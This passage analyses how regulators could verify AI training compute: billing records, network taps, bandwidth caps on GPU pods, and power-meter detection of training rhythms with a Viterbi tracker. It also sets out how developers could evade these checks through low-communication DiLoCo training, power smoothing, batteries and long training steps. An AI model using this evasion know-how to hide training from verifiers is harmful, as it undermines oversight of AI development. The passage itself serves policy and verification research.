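Simultaneous parts of a training run are harder to link than consecutive ones, because the evidence linking them is the data they exchange. Seferis and Fist admit that their method would fail if the parts could train with almost no communication. Researchers have already cut communication about 500-fold in small experiments. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained on machines that were connected over the internet and synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

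Rough arithmetic suggests this would still be visible at frontier scale. A model with DeepSeek V3's 671 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up about 1.3 TB. Sending a full copy every 38 minutes comes to about 50 TB a day from each site. DeepSeek's users exchanged 776 billion tokens with its models in a day, which is only about 3 TB of text at four bytes per token. A provider could therefore notice the difference if a customer claimed to serve text, though less easily if it claimed to serve video, and the difference will shrink as methods improve.

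*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that monitoring internet traffic would probably not work against a determined and skilled developer. It puts more trust in tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers and limiting the memory and computing power of unregistered hardware. *The Closing Window* suggests that internet companies could look for suspicious transfers, but it also doubts that this would stop a competent adversary. Traffic is therefore best treated as a possible lead. Shared billing records are the stronger defense, at least against a training run that moves from one provider to the next.

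*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the most skeptical critic, Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing". He considers governing it unrealistic because it would require total control over distributed computing. His view goes too far for now, because training a frontier model still takes a great many chips, wherever they are. It would become more persuasive if small, scattered clusters could train frontier models.

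### The privacy objection

Cloud customers trust providers with trade secrets and personal data, so they may not want those providers to report on them to a government. According to Heim and colleagues, the US government used its surveillance powers in 2022 to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They acknowledge that foreign customers might move to providers in countries with less oversight.

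One response to confidentiality concerns is that coarse data are enough to tell inference from training. Providers already have figures for the number of chips, the hours of use and the average load, none of which reveal what a model has learned or what its users ask. A provider could keep these figures to itself unless it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Seferis and Fist add that shared reports could identify customers by code numbers instead of names.

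The reply works well for estimating total compute, which needs only the bill, but less well for identifying the kind of job. More detailed readings help the classifier but reveal more about the customer, and Heim and colleagues concede that some readings from individual machines could expose details of a customer's data. Even a bill can be sensitive, since a competitor would like to know when a developer started a large run and how many chips it used. Sharing this information between providers may also conflict with antitrust law.

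In the United States, the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, may also limit monitoring. According to *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, courts might treat a provider as an agent of the government if it had no purpose of its own for monitoring customers. The article also finds that usage figures may get less protection than encrypted content, because US law gives weaker protection to information that people hand over to another company. Both points favor a scheme that relies on records providers already keep for business reasons. Any duty to check customers' identities would need its own legal basis, such as the export-control bill pending in Congress that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes.

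### When the developer owns the cloud

The main advantage of a cloud provider's billing data is that the customer can't alter them. Google and Meta lack this safeguard because they train models in their own data centers, where no outside company keeps the records. A close financial partnership between a provider and a developer creates a milder version of the problem, because both gain from fast progress and neither gains from reporting the other.

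Heim and colleagues would require a cloud provider that also develops AI to treat its own AI teams as customers and keep the same records on them. A regulator could examine these records but would have no reason to trust them, so they also suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and rules like those for corporations that run their own banks. GovAI warns of a similar gap when a developer owns some chips and rents others. The developer could send its smaller jobs to the cloud and free its own chips for training. The provider's records would then be accurate but would not include the training run.

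An inspector can check whether a company's records add up. If purchase records show 100,000 GPUs, the usage log for a 30-day month should account for 72 million GPU-hours, including idle time. If it accounts for only 50 million, the company has to explain the other 22 million. This check would not catch a company that logged every hour but labeled a training run as inference. To catch that, the inspector would need measurements of the machines themselves.

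## What traffic between chips shows

Measuring network traffic is a good way to tell training from inference, because separate groups of chips exchange data during training but mostly don't during inference. Ordinary training moves far more data between groups than inference does. The gap shrinks when operators split inference across machines or generate video, and some newer training methods exchange less data than a busy inference service does.

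### Gradients against text

In synchronous training, groups of chips average their gradients at every step, an operation called an all-reduce. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) explains that one slow group therefore delays the whole run. Each group sends one number per parameter and gets the averaged number back, so the volume of traffic depends on the model's size, not on how much text the group has processed.

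Scher and Thiergart work through the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly in pods of 128 H100s, with one copy of the model per pod. A step took about 6.2 seconds. With gradients stored as 16-bit numbers, each pod would have to send

405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 GB per second

and receive the same amount.

A pod that serves the model receives prompts and sends answers. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any of them. Meta reported that 16 GPUs could process about 5,000 prompt tokens per second or generate about 1,000 answer tokens. At those rates, 128 GPUs would receive about 85 KB of prompts or send about 17 KB of answers per second.

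A fleet of 128 such pods would have 16,384 GPUs, roughly what Meta used. In training, the pods would send 104 TB of gradients per step. In serving, they would generate about a million tokens per second, or 2.2 MB of text. That is 13.5 MB over the 6.2 seconds of a training step, so the gradients are nearly eight million times larger. Scher and Thiergart compare gradients with incoming prompts instead and get a ratio of 1.5 million. They warn that large pods may process more tokens per GPU than the 16-GPU figures suggest, but even a hundredfold error would leave a very wide gap.

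The gap exists only between pods. Llama's parameters take up 810 GB, more than a server with eight H100s can hold, so chips on several servers have to share one copy. A verifier would therefore find heavy traffic inside a pod during both training and inference.

Developers can also use pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds some of the model's layers and the pods exchange intermediate results instead of a full set of gradients. For Llama, that means 16,384 numbers per token in each direction, or about 66 KB in total. Identifying the token takes two bytes, so the gap is still around 30,000-fold, though much smaller than with a full gradient exchange.

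### Inference that moves a lot of data

When prefill and decode run on different machines, as in the racks that pair two companies' chips, the prefill machine has to send its key-value cache to the decode machine. The cache is far larger than the text it represents. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a 72-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, each of which stores keys and values for 8 attention heads of 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one token needs

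80 × 8 × 128 × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 MB.

Llama 3.1 405B is a bigger model and probably needs more cache per token. Even at 0.33 MB per token, a pod that read 40,000 prompt tokens per second and sent every cache to another pod would send about 13 GB per second. That is a tenth of the gradient traffic, whereas text alone was about a millionth. The direction of traffic still helps distinguish inference from training, since caches flow from prefill to decode while gradients flow equally both ways.

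Images and video also narrow the gap. A 1 MB image is as large as about 470,000 bare tokens, so a pod that produced 100 such images per second would send 100 MB per second.

Even text can create more traffic than its token count suggests. Chatbots usually send an answer as they generate it, with each token in its own package of about 200 bytes, according to Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. At that rate, the 168 billion tokens that DeepSeek's models wrote in a day would take up about 34 TB, although the text itself would be well under 1 TB. A low-communication training run of a model that size might send about 50 TB a day from each site, so a cloud provider that compared only daily totals could easily confuse inference with training.

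### Recording traffic with taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. On optical fiber, the tap can be a passive splitter, which diverts part of the light to a monitor and lets the rest continue. A splitter runs no software, so neither the operator nor the verifier has to trust a processor made by the other.

Cankaya and colleagues propose placing taps on every link between a data center and the outside world. Their full design also fingerprints the traffic so that a verifier can later check it against declared work, but a tap could just count the bytes sent in each direction. The design is intended for sites with 100,000 chips or more. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, plus a smaller amount for parts. Nobody has yet shown that the design works at a full-size site.

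If a whole training run takes place in one building, its gradients never leave, so taps on the outside links would miss the most obvious sign of training. The outside traffic may be very light. Taps would be more useful against a run spread over several sites. Ordinary synchronous training of Llama 3.1 405B at two sites would need about 1,000 gigabits per second in each direction, or more than ten of the 100-gigabit links that Cankaya and colleagues describe as typical at a data center's edge.

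The verifier would need taps on the links between pods to record gradient exchange within a site. Cankaya and colleagues leave those taps to later work. The taps could also record timing. In ordinary training, the same volume of data moves at every step (every 6.2 seconds in the Llama example), often with a dip in power while chips wait. Serving traffic varies with users' requests.

### Capping bandwidth between pods

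A verifier could instead limit traffic between chips, so that large training runs become too slow to be worthwhile. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, five of which include bandwidth or latency restrictions.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to limit communication between chips. In one, a fixed set of chips forms a pod with fast links inside and very little bandwidth to the outside. In the other, regulators set an adjustable limit on the number of linked chips or the total bandwidth between them. Scher and Thiergart propose adding fixed pods to existing data centers, using network equipment with a physical switch. The switch either lets a pod communicate at ordinary speeds, such as 400 gigabits per second, or limits it to about 1 megabit per second. Inspectors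 and cameras check the switch without looking at the operator's code, data or model. Scher and Thiergart rate the idea as highly feasible within two years.

At 1 Mb/s, the pod can still receive its 85 KB of prompts per second, but a single ordinary exchange of Llama's gradients would take 75 days. Pipeline parallelism would also be too slow. Scher and Thiergart consider a large model designed to pass only 5,000 numbers per token between pods, and find that a 1 Mb/s limit would let through 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the data 100-fold would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's actual training run.

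The cap would hinder legitimate inference too. Loading Llama's parameters into a pod would also take 75 days, so the operator would need short periods of full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Loading takes about 16 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors would have to supervise these periods, because the cap doesn't apply during them. Image generation would become impractical, since an entire pod could send only one 1 MB image every eight seconds. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting many pods to text and overseeing the rest more closely. Prefill and decode would have to share a pod, because the cache traffic between them is about 100,000 times the limit. Even the packaging around streamed text would exceed the limit, so the operator would have to add it outside the pod.

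For plain text, Scher and Thiergart expect well-set limits to impose little burden. They give 1 Mb/s as an illustration, but that seems too tight given DeepSeek's figures. DeepSeek's service took in 608 billion tokens a day on an average of 1,814 GPUs. At that rate, a pod of 128 GPUs would take in about 500,000 tokens per second, or 8.4 Mb/s at 17 bits per token. DeepSeek would need to compress the tokens, use pods of about 16 GPUs, which may be less efficient, or persuade the regulator to raise the cap. Scher and Thiergart think compression to less than one bit per token is likely possible.

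Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the control in the network interface, the component that connects an AI chip to the network. A secure processor there could inspect passing data and block forbidden uses. This would be more precise than a cap, but both sides would have to trust the processor. The physical switch is simpler, but an operator could easily reverse it if its government left the agreement.

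### Training that rarely communicates

The bandwidth gap depends on training that exchanges full gradients at every step. A family of methods called DiLoCo, after a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, avoids this. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for H steps without consulting the others, and then the groups compare results. If they all started from parameters θ, and the M groups have reached θ₁ to θ_M, they calculate the average change:

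Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] ÷ M

A second optimizer treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to produce the next shared starting point. With H = 100, the groups exchange data 100 times less often. They can also compress what they send, and the two reductions in traffic multiply.

The largest such runs have grown quickly. The figures below come from Lidin and colleagues, who compare their own run with two earlier ones.

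| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Exchange between sites | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Every 100 steps | 82.1% |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Every step, compressed | Not given |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Every 30 steps, compressed | 94.5% |

Covenant-72B is the largest run of this kind, according to its developers. Up to 20 participants at a time worked together over the internet, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They repeatedly trained for 20 minutes, then exchanged results for about 70 seconds. Compression made each exchange more than 146 times smaller, and exchanging only once every 30 steps brought the total reduction in traffic to roughly 4,400-fold.

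The reported link speeds are harder to accept. Lidin and colleagues say no participant needed more than 500 Mb/s for downloads. But their compression settings imply that each participant downloaded about 37 GB per round from the other 19, which would take ten minutes at that speed, not the reported 70 seconds. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the compression method, gives the same time and link speeds for an earlier test. Either the links were faster or the participants transferred less than the settings imply, so the 94.5 percent figure isn't good evidence about what slow links allow.

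The resulting model performed roughly as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model trained in an ordinary cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6 percent for LLaMA-2-70B, but did worse on some other tests. The two models differed in their data as well as their training method.

Controlled comparisons are better evidence of how much infrequent communication worsens a model. *AutoLoCo* (2026) reports a final validation loss, a measure of prediction error, of 2.723 with synchronization at every step and 2.802 with DiLoCo, about 3 percent worse. Its own variant reached 2.784 with 73 exchanges over the whole run, compared with 100 for DiLoCo. Google found no consistent penalty at up to 9 billion parameters. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo* divides the model into 24 pieces and sends one at each step while training continues,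 so no group waits for another. The резulting traffic is fairly steady, without the bursts that someone monitoring a tap might look for.

Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as at one site, while ordinary synchronous training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve better links. But a verifier would be most concerned about runs that no one had openly reserved links for, and those may have only poor links.

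Pipeline parallelism is improving as well. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a public pipeline-parallel run with 7.5 billion parameters and notes that the method needs less communication relative to computation as models grow.

### How low the cap has to be

Scher and Thiergart anticipated much of this. They assumed that developers would exchange data 100 times less often and compress it 100-fold, a 10,000-fold reduction, and chose 1 Mb/s because it would still make such a run about 100 times slower. Covenant-72B has since achieved nearly half that reduction on a real model. These are the rates for one 128-GPU pod, using the Llama figures above:

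| Traffic with other pods or the outside | Rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB per second each way |
| Sending cached prompts to decode machines | About 13 GB per second, out |
| Low-communication training, reduced 10,000-fold | 13 MB per second each way |
| Streaming answers in 200-byte packages | 1.6 MB per second, out |
| **Proposed cap** | **125 KB per second each way** |
| Prompts as bare tokens | 85 KB per second, in |
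| Answers as bare tokens | 17 KB per second, out |

Low-communication training now produces less traffic between chips than some kinds of inference. A tap between two pods might record 13 GB per second from an ordinary serving system and a thousandth of that from a training run. A verifier therefore can't use traffic volume to tell training from inference without also knowing what kind of inference the operator claims to be running.

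A cap can still work for text, but the margin between training and inference traffic has shrunk from 1.5 million-fold to about 150-fold. If the cap has to slow training 100-fold, it can allow only about one and a half times the traffic that inference needs. A cap of 8.4 Mb/s, which a service like DeepSeek's might use, would slow the same training run only about 12-fold, and a patient government might accept that delay. A cap of 1 gigabit per second, the speed of an ordinary network cable, would hardly slow it at all.

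A 1 Mb/s cap should still stop the training methods published so far. Covenant-72B's 37 GB download would take about three and a half days per round, making the run more than 200 times slower. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that standard DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges kept GPUs busy 53 percent of the time at 200 Mb/s and 36 percent at 100 Mb/s. Those figures fit a pattern in which halving the bandwidth doubles the waiting time. If this held down to 1 Mb/s, the GPUs would be busy less than 1 percent of the time.

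Small pods also make a hidden training run harder. A site with 100,000 chips would have about 780 pods of 128, so the run would have to combine hundreds of separately trained copies of the model. Covenant-72B combined at most 20. Google found slightly lower quality with 16 groups than with eight, although it expects larger models and more training data to help. A developer could train much more easily under a limit on traffic between buildings, because it might need to link only a handful of sites.

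The main doubt about using these low-communication methods for frontier training is whether they scale. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the standard formula, around 1/200 of the reporting threshold in the former US executive order. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* says it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest conventional runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if these methods continue to scale, frontier training could become hard to detect physically within a decade.

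A regulator that relied on a cap would therefore need the power to tighten it as training methods improve, and operators would need to compress their text so that inference still fit under the cap. Even then, the cap would do little to limit AI development that consists of inference. Scher and Thiergart point out that generating synthetic training data could come to dominate the cost of training, and pods can generate that data without exchanging gradients.

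## What a facility's power draw shows

Gradient exchanges change how much electricity a site uses from moment to moment. A verifier can record these changes with a meter on the supply cable, without touching the chips or seeing any data. Taps on the links between pods can also record the exchanges, but an operator may refuse access to its internal network.

In ordinary training, GPUs draw close to their rated power limit during the forward and backward passes. They draw less while they exchange gradients, because most of their arithmetic units are idle. Every GPU waits for the same exchange, so the whole cluster's power draw falls and rises, often about once a second.

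A server's power draw also fluctuates during inference, because prefill takes more power than decode. But users send requests at different times, so one server may be starting on a prompt while another is halfway through an answer, and their fluctuations partly cancel. Suppose the power draw of each of 10,000 servers swings by 1 kilowatt (kW). If they all swing together, the site's power draw swings by 10 MW. If they swing independently, the typical combined swing grows only with the square root of the number of servers, so it is about 0.1 MW. The contrast between training and inference should therefore be greater at larger sites.

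### Measurements on real machines

In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia recorded the power draw of H100 racks during a large training job. Most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second). A GPU could approach its power limit while computing and fall almost to idle while exchanging data with other GPUs. GPUs take more than half of a server's power budget, so these drops can change the draw of a whole data center by tens of megawatts. Depending on the scale of the job, the drops can also be tens of seconds apart.

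In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) at a US government laboratory recorded the power of H100s and their host processors every 0.1 seconds while fine-tuning Llama-2 70B on 2 to 16 servers, each with four GPUs. The measurements are public. Average power and its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varied, both rose linearly with the number of servers. If the servers' power had fluctuated independently, going from 2 to 16 servers would have raised the standard deviation only about 2.8-fold, whereas growth in proportion to the number of servers would raise it eightfold. The result is consistent with the servers' power rising and falling together. The standard deviation is an imperfect measure of the training rhythm because it also includes the start of the job and its pauses, and because the readings came from the machines'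 own sensors.

The same researchers trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator. On 16 servers, power ranged from about 12 to 48 kW and swung most when the job paused training to generate test images. Generating images is inference, so some of the largest swings in a training job were unrelated to the backward pass.

In *POLCA*, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2023) sent a constant stream of inference requests to eight-GPU servers. Power spiked at the start of each request, generally for less than a second, then settled at a lower level while the model generated its answer. The spikes weren't correlated between servers handling different requests, so the researchers didn't expect them to coincide across a cluster.

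The 2024 version of the work, *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, by Patel, Choukse and colleagues, reports the same pattern in Microsoft's production clusters. Training clusters had only about 3 percent of their power budget to spare, because their GPUs peaked together, while inference clusters had about 21 percent. But spare power is an unreliable sign of inference, because operators can put it to use. The paper proposes adding 30 percent more servers to inference clusters, which would raise their peak draw from 79 percent of the budget to about 103 percent, so the operator would sometimes have to slow the GPUs down. An inference cluster run this way would use as much of its budget at peak as a training cluster, and only the rhythm of its power draw would still distinguish it.

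*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) cites a director at Texas RE, which oversees the reliability of the Texas grid, who compared AI data centers to steel mills because of their "very fast, very large ramps" in power draw. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), Ricardo Bianchini of Microsoft said that training causes enormous swings that can destabilize the grid, while inference uses much less power. Bianchini also co-wrote the three Microsoft papers above, so his account isn't independent of them.

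Data centers can switch themselves off the grid to protect their equipment, whatever their chips are running, so a disturbance from a data center isn't always a sign of training. Vercellino and colleagues mention a 2024 event in Virginia, when a power line fault led to a 1,500 MW drop in data center load within 82 seconds.

Most instruments that already measure data center power are too slow to record a one-second rhythm. These are the typical intervals between readings, from Patel and colleagues and, for the utility, Choukse and colleagues:

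| Source of the reading | Interval |
|---|---|
| GPU sensor, read by software on the server | 0.1 seconds or more |
| Server's management controller | 1 to 5 seconds |
| Equipment that monitors a row of racks | 2 seconds |
| GPU sensor, read from outside the server's software | 5 seconds or more |
| Utility's check of planned against actual use | 5 to 15 minutes |

Only the first sensor in the table is fast enough, and whoever controls the server's software controls its readings. A verifier would need to install its own faster meter.

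### A simulated data center

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a single meter outside the operator's control could detect a large training run. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one.

In the simulation, one main job has 90 percent of the computing power, four small training runs share 5 percent, and four fine-tuning runs share the other 5 percent. The detector uses a five-minute recording of the facility's power draw to determine whether the main job is training or inference. A rhythm in the recording isn't enough to show that the main job is training, because the small runs also produce weak rhythms.

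For training, the researchers adapted a model that Ko and Zhu built to study grid stability. Each training run has its own typical step length, between about 0.7 and 2 seconds. Power stays high for 55 to 80 percent of the step, then falls by around 30 percent while the chips synchronize. The lengths and power levels vary randomly from step to step.

Kimpson and colleagues had to construct the inference power signal themselves, combining a steady load with random fluctuations from decode and short pulses from prefill. They deliberately made it fluctuate more than the training signal at the frequencies they searched.

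The detector can still separate inference from training because it uses a spectrum, which shows how much of a signal's fluctuation occurs at each frequency. The random fluctuations of inference are spread over many frequencies, while a cycle that repeats once a second has most of its fluctuation close to 1 Hz, which appears as a narrow spike called a line.

In a real training run, the line's frequency shifts as the run's speed changes. One overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues cite evidence that such faults can reduce speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Over a day, temperature changes alone can alter a run's speed by 1 or 2 percent. The simulation therefore lets the frequency drift away from its starting value and gradually return.

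This drift makes a detector that looks for a spike at a fixed frequency much less reliable. One such test caught 98 percent of training runs without drift, 59 percent when the frequency wandered with a standard deviation of 0.1 Hz, and 23 percent at 0.4 Hz. The test analyzed the recording in segments of about 51 seconds, which let it separate frequencies 0.02 Hz apart. If the spike wanders between 0.9 and 1.1 Hz, its power is spread over about ten of these narrow frequency bands, and none stands out. Another standard test works only if the cycle stays regular for the whole five minutes. It caught at most 3 percent of runs, with or without drift, because random variation in step length was enough to make the cycle too irregular.

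### Following a moving line

Kimpson and colleagues instead used a Viterbi tracker, which looks for the best path through a series of spectra rather than the highest spike in a single spectrum. Engineers developed the method to follow faint tones in sonar, and astronomers later used it to search for gravitational waves.

The tracker first divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping 16-second frames and calculates a spectrum for each. It keeps the frequencies from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, in 23 slots, each 0.0625 Hz wide. This gives a grid of time against frequency.

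Each cell in the grid gets a score:

L = ln(power in the cell ÷ median power in that frame)

A cell with the median power scores 0, and one with ten times the median scores about 2.3. Because each cell is compared only with others in the same frame, a general rise in the site's power doesn't look like a line.

A path picks one cell from every frame. Its total is the sum of the cells' scores, minus 1 for every slot that the path moves up or down between frames. Dividing by the number of frames gives an average, V:

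V = (sum of L along the path − number of slots moved) ÷ 36

The penalty lets the path follow a line that drifts but makes it less likely to jump between random bright cells. Within a single frame, the gain from moving one slot to a bright cell exceeds the penalty only if that cell has at least 2.7 times the power of the cell the path would otherwise use, because ln 2.7 is about 1.

There are about 10^49 possible paths, far too many to try one by one. The tracker avoids this by working forward through the frames. For each cell, it calculates the best total of any path that ends there:

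best(cell) = L(cell) + the largest value of [best(previous cell) − slots moved]

It compares only 23 previous cells for each new one. At the last frame, the largest total belongs to the best path overall, and finding that path takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

The tracker always finds some best path, even in random noise, so V needs a threshold. The researchers set it at about 0.91 so that 1 percent of simulated inference recordings would exceed it. One example inference recording scored 0.73.

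### How much the tracker caught

The tracker found essentially every training run when the drift was 0.4 Hz or less, 99 percent at 0.8 Hz, and 96 percent at 1.5 Hz. A theoretical benchmark given the exact average spectrum of training and inference caught every run, so the tracker was never more than 4 percentage points below the best possible result.

Those tests used a meter that took 20 readings per second. With slower meters, detection stayed near 100 percent down to 2 readings per second, then fell to 33 percent at one per second. A slow meter can record a fast rhythm at the wrong frequency. At 2 readings per second, for example, a 1.2 Hz cycle looks like a 0.8 Hz cycle, which the tracker can still find. However, many meters filter out rhythms too fast for them to record correctly, and such a meter would need about 3.4 readings per second to cover the whole search range.

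The meter also mustn't average over too long a period. If each reading averages power over τ seconds, a rhythm of frequency f shrinks to this fraction of its original size:

|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

For a 1 Hz rhythm, averaging over half a second leaves 64 percent of the swing. Averaging over a full second leaves none, because every reading covers one high phase and one low phase. In the simulation, the detection rate was 94 percent with half-second averages and 32 percent with one-second averages. These measurements don't require unusual equipment, but a verifier who asked an operator for "power readings every second" would get data nearly useless for this purpose.

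The 1 percent false-alarm rate is for one five-minute window. A day has 288 windows, so a site that only ran inference would cause about three false alarms a day. To judge a whole day, Kimpson and colleagues compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated inference windows. If p is roughly the share of those that scored at least as high, the window receives a weight of

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

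The verifier multiplies the weights as the windows come in and raises an alarm if the product passes 1,000. A window that scores in the top 1 percent has a weight of 5, while one in the middle has a weight of 0.7, so ordinary windows reduce the product. If two consecutive windows outscored all 5,000 simulated ones, the product would reach about 1,250 and the verifier would raise an alarm within ten minutes. As long as the windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays below 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days of inference, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

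(One practical problem is that weeks of honest inference would push the product very close to zero. After a single day it would typically be around 10^-24, and even an obvious training run would then need about an hour and a half to set off the alarm. A verifier could restart the calculation regularly, at the price of more false alarms.)

The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried raised the compute needed to train a small model by 93 percent. Even with this disguise, the test caught 87 percent of runs within a day, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run.

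These are good results, but all the recordings are synthetic. The simulated training power has some support, because Ko and Zhu took their figures from published measurements and say that it resembles public recordings. They couldn't check it against a whole facility because operators keep those data private. The simulated inference power, which affects the false-alarm rate, has less support. It follows published descriptions of how serving software works, but Kimpson and colleagues haven't compared it with measurements. A verifier would have to reset the threshold at each site, using recordings it knew contained no large training run.

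The simulated inference may be harder to tell from training than real inference is. The simulation treats inference as a single service whose fluctuations don't cancel, whereas a large site runs many separate copies of a model. On the other hand, the simulation leaves out most other activity at a real site, such as cooling equipment switching on and off.

Kimpson and colleagues ran training on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU. The rhythm of training changed the power draw by only about 0.4 percent, because a single GPU has no others to wait for. A fair test needs an outside meter measuring the combined power of many GPUs. The researchers plan to run such a test but don't yet have the hardware.

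### Other rhythms, and training without one

Loads other than training can produce the same pattern of power use. Kimpson and colleagues simulated several, including a non-AI program that alternated between high and low power, an oscillating power controller, and inference requests that arrived in regular waves. They tested three classifiers that used several other features of the recording, either alongside the tracker's score or instead of it. Each classifier labeled every load as training in at least 97 percent of recordings.

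Human users wouldn't produce the simulated waves of requests, which raised and lowered inference power by half about once a second. Batch inference is a more realistic concern, because a scheduler might start many forward passes at the same moment and then collect the results. Servers that only do prefill might also develop a regular cycle. In either case, the cycle would show up at the site's main meter only if many copies of the model stayed in step. Scientific simulations routinely run in step across many servers, so a weather model could easily look like a training run.

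Equipment can also produce spectral lines. On the A100, the card's own power control added a fluctuation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. Controllers on separate cards shouldn't stay in step, so this line should become relatively weaker in a large cluster. Gravitational-wave astronomers keep a catalog of the lines their instruments cause. A verifier could do the same for each data center, but this would require access to the hardware.

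Even a correct detection gives little information about the size of a training run. If a rule allows fine-tuning or small training runs, these may also trigger the detector, so the verifier would need other evidence, such as the site's total energy use, to judge whether a run was too large.

The tracker can miss training runs with long steps. This is a serious gap, because the largest runs, which a regulator most wants to find, can have long steps. Llama 3.1 405B's steps took 6.2 seconds, which gave it a rhythm of 0.16 Hz, below the 0.3 Hz where the search starts. The tracker might still find it, because a cycle with abrupt rises and falls also produces weaker lines at multiples of its main frequency, and the first of these would be at 0.32 Hz. A verifier could also extend the search to lower frequencies, but would need longer frames. A 16-second frame contains 16 cycles of a one-second rhythm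 but fewer than three of Llama's. A frame with 16 of Llama's cycles would last almost 100 seconds, and five minutes of recording would then be too short to follow a drifting line.

Training that isn't synchronous may not have a single line. With DiLoCo, each group of chips can keep its own rhythm, so the rhythms may partly cancel at the main meter. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a loosely synchronized run, which their classifiers recognized in 47 to 100 percent of recordings, depending on the classifier. A slower pattern might remain. Covenant-72B's groups paused about every 20 minutes to exchange results. If groups like these shared a site, even a slow meter could record the pauses, though Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo* has none.

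Choukse and colleagues ask designers of AI software to explore less synchronous training because it would put less strain on the grid. Developers therefore have a reason to adopt it that is unrelated to inspectors.

### Smoothing power for the grid

The steady one-second swing that helps a verifier is a problem for power companies. Generators and long transmission lines have natural frequencies, and a load that rises and falls at one of them can make the oscillation grow. Choukse and colleagues estimate that these frequencies range from about 0.16 Hz to more than 60 Hz, and they warn that repeated swings could damage turbine shafts. In January 2019, a malfunctioning power plant in Florida set off oscillations that ended only when the plant went offline. The plant's output swung by about 200 MW, and a very large training job could exceed that.

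The harm from training itself is less well documented. Choukse and colleagues say that several utilities have recorded effects from synchronized computing, but they cite a 2019 page from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which predates today's giant training clusters. Still, utilities can limit how fast a customer's power draw changes and how much it fluctuates, so operators have good reason to smooth it.

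One way to smooth swings in power draw is to keep GPUs busy. Microsoft's engineers wrote a program that runs unneeded multiplications whenever a GPU's power drops. It slowed training by less than 5 percent but wasted energy. Nvidia has since built a similar function into its GB200 chips. According to Nvidia, operators can set a minimum power level and limit how quickly power changes. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, setting the minimum at 90 percent of the GPU's power limit made their recorded training job use 10.5 percent more energy.

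This kind of smoothing weakens the line but wouldn't necessarily hide it. The highest floor available is 90 percent, and GPUs can briefly exceed their limit by 10 percent, so a 100 MW job could still swing by as much as 20 MW. The tracker also looks for a frequency that stands out from the ones around it, rather than measuring the size of the swing. Kimpson and colleagues simulated electrical equipment that suppressed part of the swing near the training frequency. Removing half of it reduced detection by at most 2 percentage points. Removing 90 percent or more, close to the middle of the search range, cut detection to between 45 and 63 percent. A 90 percent floor would fall between those two cases, shrinking their simulated swing by about two-thirds, from about 30 percent of peak power to 10 percent. The comparison is inexact because a floor affects all frequencies, but it suggests that a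 good meter would usually still detect the line.

Batteries and other energy storage could obscure the signal much more. They charge while the GPUs exchange gradients and discharge while the GPUs compute, so the grid has to supply only the average power.

By a rough calculation, storage that smooths power with a time constant of 10 seconds would shrink a 1 Hz swing about 63-fold, so a 30 percent swing would become one of about 0.5 percent. Llama's 6.2-second rhythm would shrink only about tenfold. Slow swings need larger and more expensive storage, as Choukse and colleagues also point out, so the long steps that fall outside the tracker's search range would at least be harder to smooth away. A very accurate meter might detect the remaining swings. Kimpson and colleagues didn't model storage large enough to flatten the load completely, and they accept that such storage would erase the signal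 at the main meter.

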